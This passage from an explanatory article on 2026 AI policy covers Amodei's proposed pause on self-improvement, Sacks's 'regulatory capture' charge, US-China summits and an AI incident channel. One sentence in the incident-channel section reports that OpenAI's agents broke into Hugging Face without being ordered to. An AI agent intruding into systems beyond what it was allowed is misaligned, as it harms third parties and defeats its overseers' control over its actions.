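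A ninety-day wait would last about as long as the shortest estimate of the American lead. Engineers could carry on with older models in the meantime, but this could still be among the proposed safeguards that slow developers the most. Amodei's plan therefore depends on either keeping China short of chips or persuading it to wait too. Doing both is hard, because chip controls are one of the policies that make Beijing distrust American intentions.

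David Sacks told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks also asked why companies need Washington's permission to slow down. Companies don't need permission, as OpenAI's partial pause shows. But a company that slows down alone can lose customers to one that doesn't, and an agreement between competitors to slow down might break antitrust law.

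Axios reported in December that Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the government to write rules that serve the industry. The charge is plausible, because Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators and could comply more easily than a startup. Karpf (2026) has no sympathy for Sacks's position that companies should be left alone, but he also distrusts Amodei's motives, noting in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and is winning the commercial race. But a limit on self-improvement would probably hold back the leading company most, and Pachocki's warning came from Anthropic's main competitor. Exempting small developers and letting an independent agency choose the evaluators would be a better way to address the suspicion.

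The plan has won few new supporters so far. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

### Washington and Beijing talk

Trump and Xi have held three summits in 2026, in May, September and November. In September they set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. The White House announcement called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while the Chinese announcement called it an AI dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

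An incident channel is meant for the point in the spiral when one government has to guess what another intends. Nobody ordered OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. If they had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Beijing could reasonably have taken it for an American attack, and a quick message might have prevented retaliation. But two days before the November summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* found no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

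Before that summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. But when Trump agreed to the channel in September, he had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

On November 19, in Shenzhen, the US and Chinese leaders agreed on what BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls minimum guardrails for AI safety. According to Bessent, as reported by AsiaOne, they also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That goes further than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent didn't say whether the promised round of the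 AI dialogue had taken place.

Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department had tightened chip controls again, including on Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad. Bessent saw no conflict between competing and agreeing on military limits, and the United States and the Soviet Union did both during the Cold War, signing arms agreements while building new missiles. Those agreements specified what each side could count, but Bessent described no way to check whether a person is involved in a military decision. He also didn't say how much that person must do, so an officer who approved each of a thousand targets after 86 seconds would seem to meet the standard.
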